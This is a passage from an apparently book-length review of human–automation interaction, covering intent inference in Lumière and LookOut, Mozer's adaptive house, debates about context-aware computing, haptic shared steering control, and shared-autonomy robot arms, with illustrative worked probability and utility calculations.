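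The team's attempts to automate the grasp show why all three properties were necessary. They first recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it. The robot could not check its own grip, and the operator had no chance to check it during the replay, so the method failed repeatedly. They then had the robot replay the steps one at a time, with a preview of each. The operator could now see a mistake coming but could only abandon the attempt and start over. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

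During the five hose runs of the contest, the team used about 50 such recordings. Half ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time by trying something else. The operator used the virtual arm for 99 percent of arm commands and moved individual joints for the rest, a kind of fallback that the crew at Warsaw lacked. According to Johnson and colleagues, the team would have failed three of the five runs without joint control, even though it would have looked like a feature to remove by most usage statistics.

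Johnson's team won with 52 of a possible 60 points, against 39 for the runner-up. Its robot and the runner-up's each fell 12 times, so the team did not win by avoiding falls. The team credits its ability to recover when something went wrong. A contest can't isolate the cause, however, because the teams also differed in skill and software, and Johnson's team had put a great deal of work into its walking algorithm. The record of what the operator did is more persuasive than the score, since it shows particular runs that the team rescued because the operator could see a problem and correct it.

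### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Johnson and colleagues presented their robot as a teammate, and some researchers think that word is a mistake. "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners," the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) wrote in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, explicitly criticizing Johnson's 2014 paper. He argued that computers should support people's work, and that designers who stop imitating human partners will make better use of features people lack, such as advanced sensors and information-rich displays. He also wanted it to be clear that people are responsible for the results. He pointed out that people who use an elevator or a camera appreciate the automation but think of themselves as operating the device.

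Shneiderman also objected to scales that run from full human control to full automation, because they imply that more of one means less of the other. He treated human control and automation as separate dimensions and argued that designers should usually aim for high automation, and also for high human control when the task is complex or poorly understood.

Klein and colleagues, who advocated team play, had already answered part of this when they considered a similar objection from the computer scientist William Clancey. Clancey preferred to call software agents "assistants" because he thought real collaboration required a conscious partner with projects of its own. Klein and colleagues were sympathetic and agreed that working with a machine was very different from working with a person, but they kept the language of teamwork because they thought it would help designers build automation that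 surprised people less often.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) gave a more practical reason in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They wrote that in fast-changing work, few things are more troublesome than a colleague who does every task perfectly alone but can't coordinate with others. The agent in the block game fits that description well. Bradshaw and colleagues also held that only people can bear responsibility for outcomes and decide how much authority a machine has, and they rejected single scales of autonomy as firmly as Shneiderman later did.

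So the two sides disagree less about design than about vocabulary. Johnson's robot had a good deal of automation, and its operator could inspect and override nearly everything it did. Shneiderman recommends this combination for difficult tasks. He has the better case about how users understand the terms. He criticized the name of Tesla's Autopilot for suggesting more ability than the system had, and "teammate" could mislead people in the same way, since they may expect a teammate to notice when they are in trouble.

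The questions from the teamwork research are useful to designers even for a device that nobody would call a teammate. One of Shneiderman's own examples is the interlock that keeps pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear indicates that the aircraft is on the ground. He lists it among the safeguards that prevent pilots' mistakes, and on most flights it does. At Warsaw, such an interlock kept the reversers shut when the crew needed them. A designer who had asked what the crew needed to observe, predict and direct during a landing might have given them a sign that only one side of the landing gear had touched the ground, and a way to override the lockout.

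## Software assistants and smart homes that guess what people want, 1998 to 2007

The A320's interlock treated an aircraft as either in flight or on the ground, and the PARC photocopier's help program assigned each user a single plan, so neither could represent uncertainty. In the 1990s, researchers at Microsoft built programs that assigned a probability to each goal a user might have and offered help only when the help seemed likely enough to be welcome.

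### Experts in another room

Intent inference means estimating a person's goal from observed behavior. Microsoft Research started its Lumière project in 1993 to infer the goals of people using the Excel spreadsheet, and Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) described the work in *The Lumière Project*. They first tested whether human experts could infer these goals. They gave Excel users a set of tasks and told them that an experimental help system would track their work and sometimes guess how to help. Experts in another room, who could see the user's screen but did not know the tasks, gave the advice instead. Horvitz and colleagues described this as watching through the "keyhole" of the interface, the same word Suchman had used for the copier's access to its users.

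The experts could work out what users were trying to do, sometimes only after a period of confusion, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Wrong guesses caused problems because users read the advice carefully, though they knew the system was experimental, and often tried the features it described even when the advice didn't fit their goals. The expert then saw them using those features, took this as proof of a good guess and sent more advice like it. A program that learns from what users do after its suggestions could make the same mistake.

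With practice, the experts offered advice less readily and broke it into small steps. They also learned to begin with a condition, such as "if you are trying to do x," so that users with a different goal could tell immediately that the advice didn't apply.

### From clues to probabilities

The study also suggested signs that a person needs help, such as searching through menus, pausing after a burst of activity, undoing a recent action, or opening a dialog box and closing it without using it. None is conclusive, since someone who pauses may be stuck or may have answered the phone. Lumière therefore combined them in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects and uses probabilities to show how strong each link is.

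A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates the principle. If users want help at one moment in five, the odds that a user wants help are 1 to 4. If a pause is 2.5 times as likely when users want help as when they don't, a pause raises the odds to 2.5 to 4, a probability of 38 percent. If a search through several menus is five times as likely, observing both raises the odds to 12.5 to 4, or 76 percent. This multiplication assumes that pauses and menu searches are independent of each other, both when users want help and when they don't.

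Lumière also gave some clues less weight as they aged. Experts set how long each of these clues kept its full weight and how quickly it then faded, for example by half after a certain number of further actions. Jim's set speed of 110 and the copier's record of a bound document had no such limit. The right rate still depends on the fact, and the experts had to estimate it.

Getting the clues was difficult because Excel's programmers had not designed it to report what its users were doing. The Excel team had to produce a special version, which still reported only some mouse and keyboard actions. The prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem and recognized about 600 terms in typed questions. When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, a small window appeared with suggestions and a "volume control" for changing the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it showed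 a brief apology and closed, and the program did not repeat the offer until its list of likely topics changed.

In January 1997 Microsoft shipped a descendant of this prototype, the Office Assistant, as an animated character in Office 97. The Assistant covered far more user goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each program, but Microsoft left out much of what had made the prototype cautious. The Assistant kept no profile of the user's skills and considered only a few simple, recent actions. When a user typed a question, it analyzed the words without considering what the user had just been doing. Microsoft also left out the step that calculated whether a user would welcome an interruption. The Assistant showed the results of its Bayesian analysis only when a user asked for help, so anything it offered unprompted did not come from that analysis. Users' reactions to the Assistant are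 therefore a poor test of the method that Horvitz and colleagues had developed.

### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave a rule for deciding what a program should do when it has only a probability that its user wants something, and applied the rule in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program. Trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, LookOut read each message its user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It could then fill in an appointment for the user to check, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

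Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning its average value once each outcome is weighted by its probability. He gave no numbers, so the values here are illustrative, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | User wants help | User does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Doing nothing is worth 0.4 even when the user wants help, because the user can still open the calendar by hand. Let p be the probability that the user wants help. Then:

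act = 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

do nothing = 0.4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

Acting and doing nothing have equal expected value when p = 1 − 0.6p, which gives p = 1/1.6 = 0.625. Above that probability, acting is better. The threshold is above one half because needless action lowers the value from 1 to 0, while a missed chance to help lowers it only from 1 to 0.4.

Asking adds a third line:

ask = 0.8 × p + 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p

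Asking is better than doing nothing when 0.7 + 0.1p is more than 1 − 0.6p, which is true when p is above 0.3/0.7, about 0.43. Acting is better than asking when p is more than 0.7 + 0.1p, which is true when p is above 0.7/0.9, about 0.78. The program should therefore ask when p is between 0.43 and 0.78. With these values, it would leave the invented Excel user alone after the pause, when p is 0.38, and ask after the search through the menus, when p is 0.76.

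The thresholds depend on the circumstances. A missed chance to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, and lowering its value from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the threshold for acting rather than doing nothing from 0.625 to 0.53. A small change can also rule out asking. With a missed chance still valued at 0.4, if the question is slightly more annoying, so that asking is worth 0.65 when the user wants help and 0.55 when not, asking is never the best option, however likely the user is to want help.

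Much of LookOut's design limited the disruption caused by wrong guesses. When it could not identify a day, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week instead of guessing at an appointment. If a busy user ignored its question, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz also measured how long several users spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service. They spent more time on longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before offering to help with those.

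### What the rule assumes

The calculation needs calibrated probabilities. When a program sets p at 0.8, the user should want help about 80 percent of the time. If the true figure is 50 percent, the program still acts, which is worth 0.5 on average, while asking would have been worth 0.75 and doing nothing 0.7. The program has then chosen the worst of the three options, even though its arithmetic is correct.

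The assistant also needs the right utilities, and people differ in how much they mind an interruption. LookOut came with default values based on its designers' estimate of users' patience. Users could replace these values or set the two thresholds directly.

A third assumption is that the model includes the user's actual goal. LookOut distinguished users who wanted to schedule something from users who did not. Someone who opened a message about a meeting to find an excuse for missing it would have fallen into one of these groups, though neither describes what that person wanted. Probabilities can express uncertainty among the goals a designer has listed, but they don't show whether the list is missing one.

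Horvitz did not report whether people scheduled meetings faster or with fewer mistakes when they used LookOut, so the case for the rule rests mainly on its logic. That logic has lasted, and Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, calls it "the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems" in course slides. It is most useful for showing designers that confidence alone is not a reason to act, because the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

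### The house that learned its owner's habits

Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, fitted his own home with sensors, actuators and about five miles of cable. Neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, controlled the equipment. The system learned when he came and went and which rooms he used, and set the lights, heating and hot water accordingly. It was meant to save energy and spare him from touching the controls. If he adjusted a light by hand, the system treated this as evidence that it had failed to meet his needs, and learned from it.

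*The Neurothermostat* (Mozer and colleagues, 1996) described a heating controller that weighed the cost of energy against the discomfort of a cold house. At each step, the controller searched for the series of decisions with the lowest expected cost over a fixed period ahead, carried out the first decision, and then searched again with fresh information. The simulations used records of people's comings and goings from a real residence, along with artificial records that varied in regularity. The controller had reliably lower costs than three conventional ways of running a heating system, across different weightings of comfort and energy.

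These were simulations, so they show that the controller made good use of predictable habits but not what it was like to live with. In his 2006 talk, Norman, who had once taught Mozer, said that Mozer would sometimes still be at work at seven in the evening, realize that his house had turned on the heat because it predicted he would be home, and decide that he had better go. According to Norman, Mozer described many such irritations, but each also gave him material for another research paper. Norman doubted that anyone else would be as tolerant.

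The controller may well have made the right decision on those evenings. Suppose heating an empty house wastes $1 and coming home to a cold one is as bad as losing $3. Heating in advance is then worthwhile whenever the chance of his arrival is above 25 percent, so a well-designed controller would often heat an empty house. Mozer knew he was staying late, but the controller lacked that information. A message from his office could have supplied it, whereas more data about his past habits could only have improved the controller's predictions.

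Norman also pointed out that Mozer lived alone, and that it wasn't obvious how the system would work for two people. If one person turns the heat up and another turns it down, a controller that learns from manual adjustments gets contradictory feedback. The occupants' preferences then conflict, as well as the system's predictions, and better sensors would not determine whose comfort should count for more.

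Predictive heating has since saved energy in an occupied house. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reports tests in Indiana from January to March 2023. The controller cut daily heating energy by 19 percent on average (95 percent confidence interval, 13 to 24 percent), and the residents' survey answers indicated that they stayed comfortable. This supports Mozer's general approach to heating, but it doesn't show how much of the saving, if any, came from guessing what the residents would do.

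### Whether a machine can sense context

Mozer's system was an early example of what researchers came to call context-aware computing, in which devices respond to the setting in which people use them. Researchers disagreed about what "context" meant. Some had defined it by example, as location and the identities of nearby people and objects, while others had offered synonyms such as "environment." Dey (2001) objected in *Understanding and Using Context* that such definitions are hard to apply, because a list of examples doesn't help a designer decide whether something not on the list counts as context. With two colleagues, Dey defined context as "any information that can be used to characterize the situation of entities." An entity could be a person, a group, or a physical or computational object.

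Dey's Context Toolkit put this into practice by giving programmers ready-made components that collected and interpreted sensor data. A programmer could then write an application that used the fact that two people were in the same room, without dealing with the sensors that detected them.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, Dourish (2004) identified four assumptions behind work of this kind: that context is information, that designers can specify in advance what belongs to it, that what counts as context stays the same each time an activity occurs, and that context is separate from the activity within it. Dourish rejected all four, arguing that people produce context through what they do together.

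His example was two people discussing a book. Their location is at most background to the conversation until one of them remarks that the place is too public and suggests moving, which makes the location the topic. A location sensor would give the same reading before and after the remark, although the location has become much more important to them.

Dourish noticed that pioneers of the field had cited Suchman as an inspiration. They took her study as a reason to make computers respond to the settings they were used in, and began encoding those settings. But Suchman's criticism, as Dourish understood it, applied to any attempt to capture human action in such a model, so a more detailed model would not answer it.

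Dourish argued persuasively that no list of facts can settle in advance what matters to people. Sensed facts are still useful, though. A navigation system needs the car's location whether or not anyone is talking about it, and the Indiana house needed a temperature reading. Dey's definition is also looser than Dourish's four assumptions suggest, because information that "can be used" to characterize a situation need not characterize it fully. Dourish's argument is harder to rebut when a machine's next action depends on what people currently mean by a remark, a silence or a meeting.

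### Showing what the system has inferred

In *Intelligibility and Accountability*, Bellotti and Edwards (2001) imagined a building whose computers can locate people and connect calls to them. If a call comes in while someone is dictating a document, whether to connect it could depend on who is calling, whether the document is a letter of resignation, and whether the person is wearing a suit, a robe or nothing at all. Bellotti and Edwards argued that a machine could not reliably sense or infer all this, and that only the person could decide. To decide, the person would need to know what the system was about to do and why. They therefore wanted such systems to show users what they have inferred, the evidence for it and what they are doing as a result.

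An ordinary thermostat can measure a room's temperature but cannot determine whether the room is too hot for someone who has just come back from a run. She can change the setting, and if the room stays hot while the display shows a reasonable temperature, she can work out that the air conditioning is faulty. If the thermostat were hidden and had no display, it might control the temperature just as well, but she could not tell what was wrong.

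Bellotti and Edwards worried that toolkits like Dey's would hide how a system reached its conclusions. If one component interprets the sensor data and another acts on the result, the second may have no record of that interpretation to show the user. Suppose a conference program infers that two people are in the same session and shares their notes. They may want to know whether it relied on an infrared signal, which needs a clear line of sight, or on radio, which only needs them to be close together. In Bellotti and Edwards's own research, many people were uncomfortable about sharing notes at all.

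The two researchers had also experienced a system that gave no feedback. PEPYS, at Xerox's EuroPARC laboratory, recorded what people were doing and often made wrong inferences about it. One of the researchers discovered that it had been tracking her movements before she volunteered to use it.

Bellotti and Edwards's advice about control closely resembles Horvitz's rule. They wrote that a system can act when there is only slight doubt about what the user wants, as long as the user can easily correct it. It should ask the user to confirm the action first when the doubt is significant, and offer a choice when it has no real basis for a guess. They found Microsoft Word's automatic corrections infuriating and criticized them for following only the first of these policies. Word was usually right, but it was hard to stop when it was wrong. So although Bellotti and Edwards had much less faith in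 machine inference than Horvitz did, they would have built software fairly similar to his.

Explanations also have drawbacks, since each one takes attention, and a system that displays its doubts may lose its users' trust even when its guesses are good. Relying on people to supply the missing facts is also a problem. Bellotti and Edwards noted that people are very poor at keeping a system informed about such things as whether they are available, and thought that users should not have to update this information constantly.

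### Two monologues

Norman was more pessimistic about such exchanges. People command their machines and the machines command them, he said in his 2006 talk, but "two monologues don't make a dialogue." He imagined driving on a winding road and noticing that his wife was tense. He could ask her what was wrong, reassure her or drive differently. If the car instead tightened the seat belts, beeped and began to brake, he could not find out what it was reacting to or explain that he had the bend under control, so he could only slow down.

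Norman developed the argument in *The Design of Future Things* (2007). According to Times Higher Education's review of the book, he objected to semi-autonomous systems, which have to trade control with a person although the two lack common ground. He accepted autonomous systems that work well without people, and devices that help people and leave them in control. In the talk he had said more bluntly that there should be full automation or none, and that the kinds in between cause the trouble. One of his examples was a Porsche whose driver could switch off the stability control. If the driver braked too quickly, the system came back on without any indication.

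Norman proposed instead that machines give people information in a form they can absorb without effort, and leave the decision to them. Aircraft already warned of a stall by shaking the pilot's control stick. General Motors had tried a car seat that vibrated on the side where another vehicle was too close, and drivers understood it without instruction.

For the home, he preferred the work of another former student, Abigail Sellen, at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. Her group had built devices that did not have to infer what anyone wanted. One was an electronic message board for families. A father could send it a message from his phone asking for a lift from the station, and whoever went to fetch him would write that on the board so that nobody else set out. The group also made refrigerator magnets labeled with the days of the week, each of which glowed on its day to draw attention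 to a note.

Norman also wanted displays to be no more precise than the information behind them. In December 2005 a Southwest Airlines jet ran off a snowy runway at Chicago's Midway airport and killed a child in a car. Norman said the pilots had entered the runway condition as "wet", and their landing calculator had shown 500 feet to spare. An entry of "very wet" would have left 30 feet. The calculator gave its answer to the foot, although the state of the runway, the aircraft's weight and the point of touchdown were all partly guesses. Norman thought the pilots might have realized they could fail to stop if it had displayed a range.

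### Objections to Norman's alternative

Information helps only if somebody takes it in. Norman himself described a two-hour drive in Japan during which the navigation system talked almost constantly and everyone ignored it. He believed that sound and vibration could solve this problem, but a family with twenty glowing magnets would ignore those too. Some decisions also have to be made faster than a person can make them. Norman counted anti-skid brakes among the successes of full automation, and a device that only advised drivers when to release the brakes would be useless.

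The same brakes show a weakness in his categories. Later in the talk he listed them under "mind reading," along with stability control, and said that professional drivers hated both because they sometimes skid on purpose. Whether such a system is full or partial automation depends on who is driving and why. Adaptive cruise control likewise needs little help from the driver on a steady highway but a good deal on an exit ramp. A designer can't follow a rule against partial automation without knowing every situation in which people will use the machine.

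Partial automation is not always dangerous. LookOut did part of the job when it opened the calendar at roughly the right week, and a wrong guess wasted a few seconds of the user's time. The partial automation in Norman's accident cases was dangerous because people had no sign that it needed help, or too little time to respond. When an audience member asked whether he really meant that automation should be all or nothing, Norman conceded that people should take advantage of automation that works most of the time, as long as they always know what it is doing.

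Norman's main opponent was David Woods, who wanted designers to make machines better team players. Norman recalled that Woods finally asked him, in exasperation, whether he held a "fundamental asymmetry hypothesis." Norman said yes, because people have a kind of knowledge that nobody knows how to put into machines. But Woods and his colleagues had already accepted a large asymmetry when they compared future software agents to a young child or a novice. People work with novices by giving them limited jobs and expecting them to ask when they are unsure. LookOut did this with a single question about an appointment, which its user could answer with "yes," "not now" or "go away."

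## People and machines acting on the same controls, 2005 to 2026

LookOut could ask a question and wait, because scheduling an appointment can take a few extra seconds. A system that corrects a car drifting out of its lane has no time to ask, and the driver's hands are already on the wheel. Engineers use the term shared control when a person and a machine act on the same controls at the same time. The machine has to infer the person's goal from movements that it is partly causing.

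### Eighty percent of the steering

A lane-keeping system senses where the car is between the lane markings, but not why it is moving toward one of them. The driver may have fallen asleep, may be changing lanes without signaling, or may be giving a cyclist more room. The car's position in the lane can be the same in all these cases.

In his 2006 talk, Norman described how Honda had dealt with this. When the car began to leave its lane, the system steered it back with only 80 percent of the necessary torque, or turning force, so the driver had to supply the rest. It checked whether the driver was turning the wheel and beeped if not. If the driver still did nothing, the system switched itself off.

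Norman said that switching off sounded crazy at first, because it happened at the most dangerous time. But he thought Honda was worried that drivers who could rely on a full correction would learn to ignore the warnings. The missing 20 percent also gave the system information, since a driver who supplied it was evidently awake and agreed with the correction. A driver who supplied nothing might be happy to let the car drift toward an exit, in which case switching off was appropriate, but might also be asleep and need the correction.

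### What a glance in the mirror reveals

A lane-keeping system could guess better if it also used the driver's behavior as evidence. Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of drifts toward the next lane are intended lane changes. Drivers glance in the mirror before 70 percent of the intended changes and before 10 percent of the other drifts. After a glance, the probability of an intended change is:

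(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64

Out of 100 drifts, 22 follow a glance. Of those 22, 14 are lane changes and 8 are unintended.

The initial 20 percent is called the prior, and it is where context enters the calculation. It might suit a driver stuck behind a slow truck, while 10 percent might suit one on an open road. With the lower prior, the same glance gives:

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.16 ≈ 0.44

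If resisting an intended lane change is as bad as ignoring an unintended drift, the system should give way whenever the probability that the driver intends to change lanes is above 0.5. It should therefore let the car move over behind the truck but steer it back on the open road, although the driver did the same thing both times. As with LookOut, the threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If ignoring a drift is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the system should steer back in both cases.

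A turn signal would leave little doubt that the driver is changing lanes. If drivers signal before 60 percent of lane changes and 2 percent of other drifts, and signals and glances are independent of each other, then the probability of a lane change after both a signal and a glance is 98 percent behind the truck and 96 percent on the open road, so the prior has little effect when the evidence is this strong.

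Designers can estimate these figures from recorded drives. A robot arm may have to reach for objects that nobody has recorded anyone reaching for, so researchers calculate the probabilities from a model of how people pursue goals. A common model, noisy rationality, assumes that people usually do what serves their goal and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

P(action | goal) is proportional to e^(−β × cost)

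Here the cost is how much the action sets the person back, and β is how reliably the person acts in line with the goal. Suppose the arm is midway between a cup on the left and a block on the right, the two are equally likely targets, and a push in the wrong direction has a cost of 1. If β is 1, a push to the left is about 2.7 times as likely from someone who wants the cup as from someone who wants the block. One such push raises the probability of the cup to 73 percent, and three raise it to 95 percent. If β is 0.2, three pushes raise it only to 65 percent, because the model treats most of the person's movements as noise.

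### Guidance through the steering wheel

A wrong guess by the automation can do less harm if the driver can feel it and push back. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control* ("haptic" means related to touch), discussed systems in which the person and the automation both apply force to one control, such as a steering wheel, and the position of that control steers the vehicle. A driver with both hands on the steering wheel feels a correction immediately, whereas the pilots in the fuel-leak case had to look at their control wheel to discover that the autopilot was correcting.

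In many designs, the guidance acts like a spring attached to the steering angle that the system recommends:

guidance torque = stiffness × (recommended angle − actual angle)

If the stiffness is 0.2 newton-meters per degree, for example, a driver who holds the wheel 10 degrees from the recommended angle feels a pull of 2 newton-meters. Zero stiffness gives manual steering, and very high stiffness gives, in effect, full automation. Between these extremes, a stiffer spring helps more when the system is right but is harder to overpower when the system is wrong. Abbink and colleagues found that most researchers had chosen the stiffness by trial and error. Some also cap the force. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) limited the guidance to 5 of the motor's possible 70 newton-meters so that drivers could always overrule it.

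Opposed forces on the steering wheel are evidence of conflict. In *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015) estimated how much the driver and the assistance system each contributed to the car's motion by combining the torque each applied with the car's sideways velocity. In simplified form, the estimate is torque multiplied by velocity. Suppose the car is moving left at 0.5 meters per second while the driver applies 2 newton-meters to the left and the system applies 1 to the right. The driver's product is +1 and the system's is −0.5, so the driver is making a move that the system opposes. Nishimura and colleagues used this measure to build a lane-keeping system that could switch to the lane the driver was heading for. The system made lane changes smoother and improved lane keeping.

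In trials, haptic guidance clearly helps when the driver and the system agree on the path. In a 2005 study by Griffiths and Gillespie, which Abbink and colleagues describe, guidance improved lane following by at least 30 percent and reduced the demand on drivers' visual attention by about 29 percent. But when the researchers placed obstacles in the lane, drivers with guidance made more effort and hit more obstacles than drivers without it. The system kept pulling them toward the middle of the lane, where the obstacles were.

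Abbink's group at Delft University of Technology tried two remedies. In one, the system switched its recommended path to the next lane if the surroundings allowed it and the driver pushed hard enough. To drivers this felt like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the turn signal reduced the force needed. The other remedy was for obstacles that appeared suddenly. The system reduced the stiffness around the steering angle that led into the obstacle, which made it easier to turn either way, and then guided the driver along the path they chose. It therefore did not have to guess which way the driver wanted to go. In a driving simulator, drivers crashed less often and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner.

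Even so, some people in these trials complained of fighting the system, and most of the experiments recorded occasional spikes in the forces between driver and machine. Such conflict may not show in the car's path. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) simulated tense and relaxed drivers. Without conflict, the car strayed at most 0.25 meters from its intended position. One type of conflict raised this to 0.64 meters when the driver was tense, but another produced the smallest errors of all, though with higher steering forces.

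A driver's lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) found that distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow guidance of fixed strength, so a loose grip can mean either agreement or inattention. Honda faced the same ambiguity. Guidance that adapted to muscle activity in the driver's forearm gave both attentive and distracted drivers a lower workload and a lower risk of leaving the lane than fixed guidance or manual steering did.

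Abbink and colleagues acknowledged that most studies had compared haptic guidance with manual driving rather than with full automation and had assumed that the recommended path was correct. They also found little evidence about long-term effects, such as whether drivers come to depend on the guidance or lose their skills.

### Robot arms that guess what to pick up

Robotics researchers use the term shared autonomy for systems that infer a user's goal and help to reach it. The usual method is to blend two commands:

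command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

α runs from 0 for manual control to 1 for full automation, and in many systems it rises with the robot's confidence about the goal. Blending can fail even when both commands are sensible. If the user steers left around a vase and the robot steers right around it, an equal blend of the two commands leads straight into the vase.

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, were more concerned that blending gives little help until the robot is confident about a single goal. In one experiment, people used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food with a fork. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six kinds of movement at a time, so users had to keep switching modes. For 69 percent of the time, the blending system was not confident enough to help. It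 took 29 seconds on average to become confident, and by then the user had usually finished the hardest part, turning the fork to point downward.

The researchers instead had the robot choose movements that were useful for several possible goals. All three bites required the fork to point down and approach the plate, so the robot could start doing that before it knew which bite the user wanted. In data from 22 people, users finished faster and succeeded more often with this method than with blending or direct control, and eight never had to switch modes. Users also ranked it above blending.

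But people felt less in control as the robot did more. On average they ranked direct control above both blending and full automation, although this difference could be due to chance. Full automation was fastest, but the robot chose the bite itself, and one person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted."

The disagreement was clearer in an earlier experiment in which ten people picked up objects. The new method was again faster and required less joystick movement, but people felt more in control with blending and, if anything, preferred it. One participant admitted they were a little faster with the new method but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own." Recordings showed that people who preferred blending had often pushed against the new method's assistance.

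In the feeding experiment, the camera sometimes misjudged the position of a bite. When users tried to correct the fork, the robot kept moving it back to the wrong place, much as the autopilots at Nagoya kept restoring a climb the first officer did not want.

Wrong guesses can't explain all of the discomfort. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, gave a robot arm the correct target in advance, so it did not have to guess. Their 24 participants still felt less in control of the arm's movements when α, the level of assistance, was higher, even though the arm took a shorter path. When people could set α themselves with a dial, it averaged at or near 0.5 in about 54 percent of trials, was near full assistance in about 20 percent, and was fully manual in 5 percent. The dial started at 0.5, which the researchers acknowledged may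 have biased people toward that setting. In two thirds of the trials, people did not change the setting after the trial began.

Few of the people in these experiments needed a robot arm in daily life. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, who could control a robot arm manually or let it work automatically. Automatic operation took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

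More recent results suggest that people mind assistance less when they can see which goal the robot has inferred. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling, using the same assistance with different displays. Drawing a box around the object the robot had picked as the likely target made its inferred goal match the user's sooner, and people made fewer corrections. Spoken feedback also helped, but people generally preferred visual feedback. Few people preferred direct control (4 percent for shelving and 8 percent for sorting) or assistance without any display (8 percent for shelving and 4 percent for sorting).

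The amount of detail participants preferred varied by task. For shelving, which involved two kinds of item, 52 percent preferred a display of every possible target with its probability. For sorting, on a more cluttered table, only 16 percent preferred that display, while 48 percent preferred the single box. The participants came from a university campus and averaged 28 years old, so other users may prefer a different amount of detail.

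A system can also assist a person without knowing their goal. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019) describes assistance that changed a person's commands to keep the robot safe, without assuming any particular task. Users strongly preferred having this assistance and did not find it frustrating. Such a system can stop a robot from falling or crashing, but it cannot help with actions that depend on knowing the goal, such as steering a fork toward a marshmallow.

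### A robot that turned for home

In these studies, the machine was meant to help with the person's task. *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) set up a case in which there was a good reason for the machine to abandon the task. Thirteen French defense staff with experience operating robots sat in a closed room and controlled a real ground vehicle outdoors, out of their sight. The vehicle drove itself to a search area, where the operator took over with a joystick to read short messages on both sides of a metal target. While the operator was doing this, the experimenters triggered a low-battery warning, and the vehicle set off for its base.

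Moving the joystick stopped the vehicle from leaving, but it turned back toward base as soon as the operator let go. The screen showed an orange battery icon with the words "Low battery," a flashing mode change and a new mission stage, "Back to base." The operators had learned all these signs in training and had practiced the correct response, letting the vehicle go, once.

Nine of the 13 kept trying to read the target. They said afterward that the vehicle's behavior had surprised them and that they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes on the screen. An eye tracker showed that none of the nine looked at the battery icon during the 50 seconds available. The other four looked at it, understood the problem and let the vehicle leave.

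| During the conflict | Nine who persisted | Four who let it go |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in heart rate above rest | 17 beats per minute | 3 beats per minute |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Average number of display areas viewed | 3.1 | 7.8 |

On the exit ramp, Jim had more of the relevant information than his car did, but here the vehicle had the decisive fact and the operators missed it. Giving them final authority therefore only prolonged the conflict. The vehicle had no information about whether anyone had seen the warning, but it could have treated an operator who repeatedly took the joystick as a sign that nobody had.

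The figures fit the researchers' view that conflict narrows people's attention, but don't establish it. The nine had higher heart rates and looked at fewer parts of the screen even before the battery warning, so their narrow attention may have caused the conflict as well as resulted from it. The group of four was too small for statistical comparison, and the experiment included only one kind of conflict. Still, it is striking that most of a trained group missed a warning they had practiced minutes before.

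Dehais and colleagues argued that adding more alarms would not help people who were already ignoring several. They suggested briefly replacing the video with an explanation of the problem, and reported that this had worked with pilots.

### What behavior can't settle

If the vehicle had tried to infer from the joystick what its operator wanted, it would have needed some assumption about how sensibly the operator was acting. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this assumption can't be learned from behavior alone. They modeled a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, the only part an observer sees.

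Suppose a driver moves left whenever there is a slow truck ahead. One explanation is that she wants to overtake and acts sensibly. Another is that she wants to stay behind the truck but always does the opposite of what she should. A third is that she wants nothing and moves left by reflex. All three predict the same steering in every situation, so a complete record of her driving would not show which is correct.

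Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. A description that reverses both the driver's wants and her planning is barely longer, and the reflex explanation is simpler than any realistic account of human goals and biases. A machine therefore needs what they call normative assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and it cannot learn these from observation alone.

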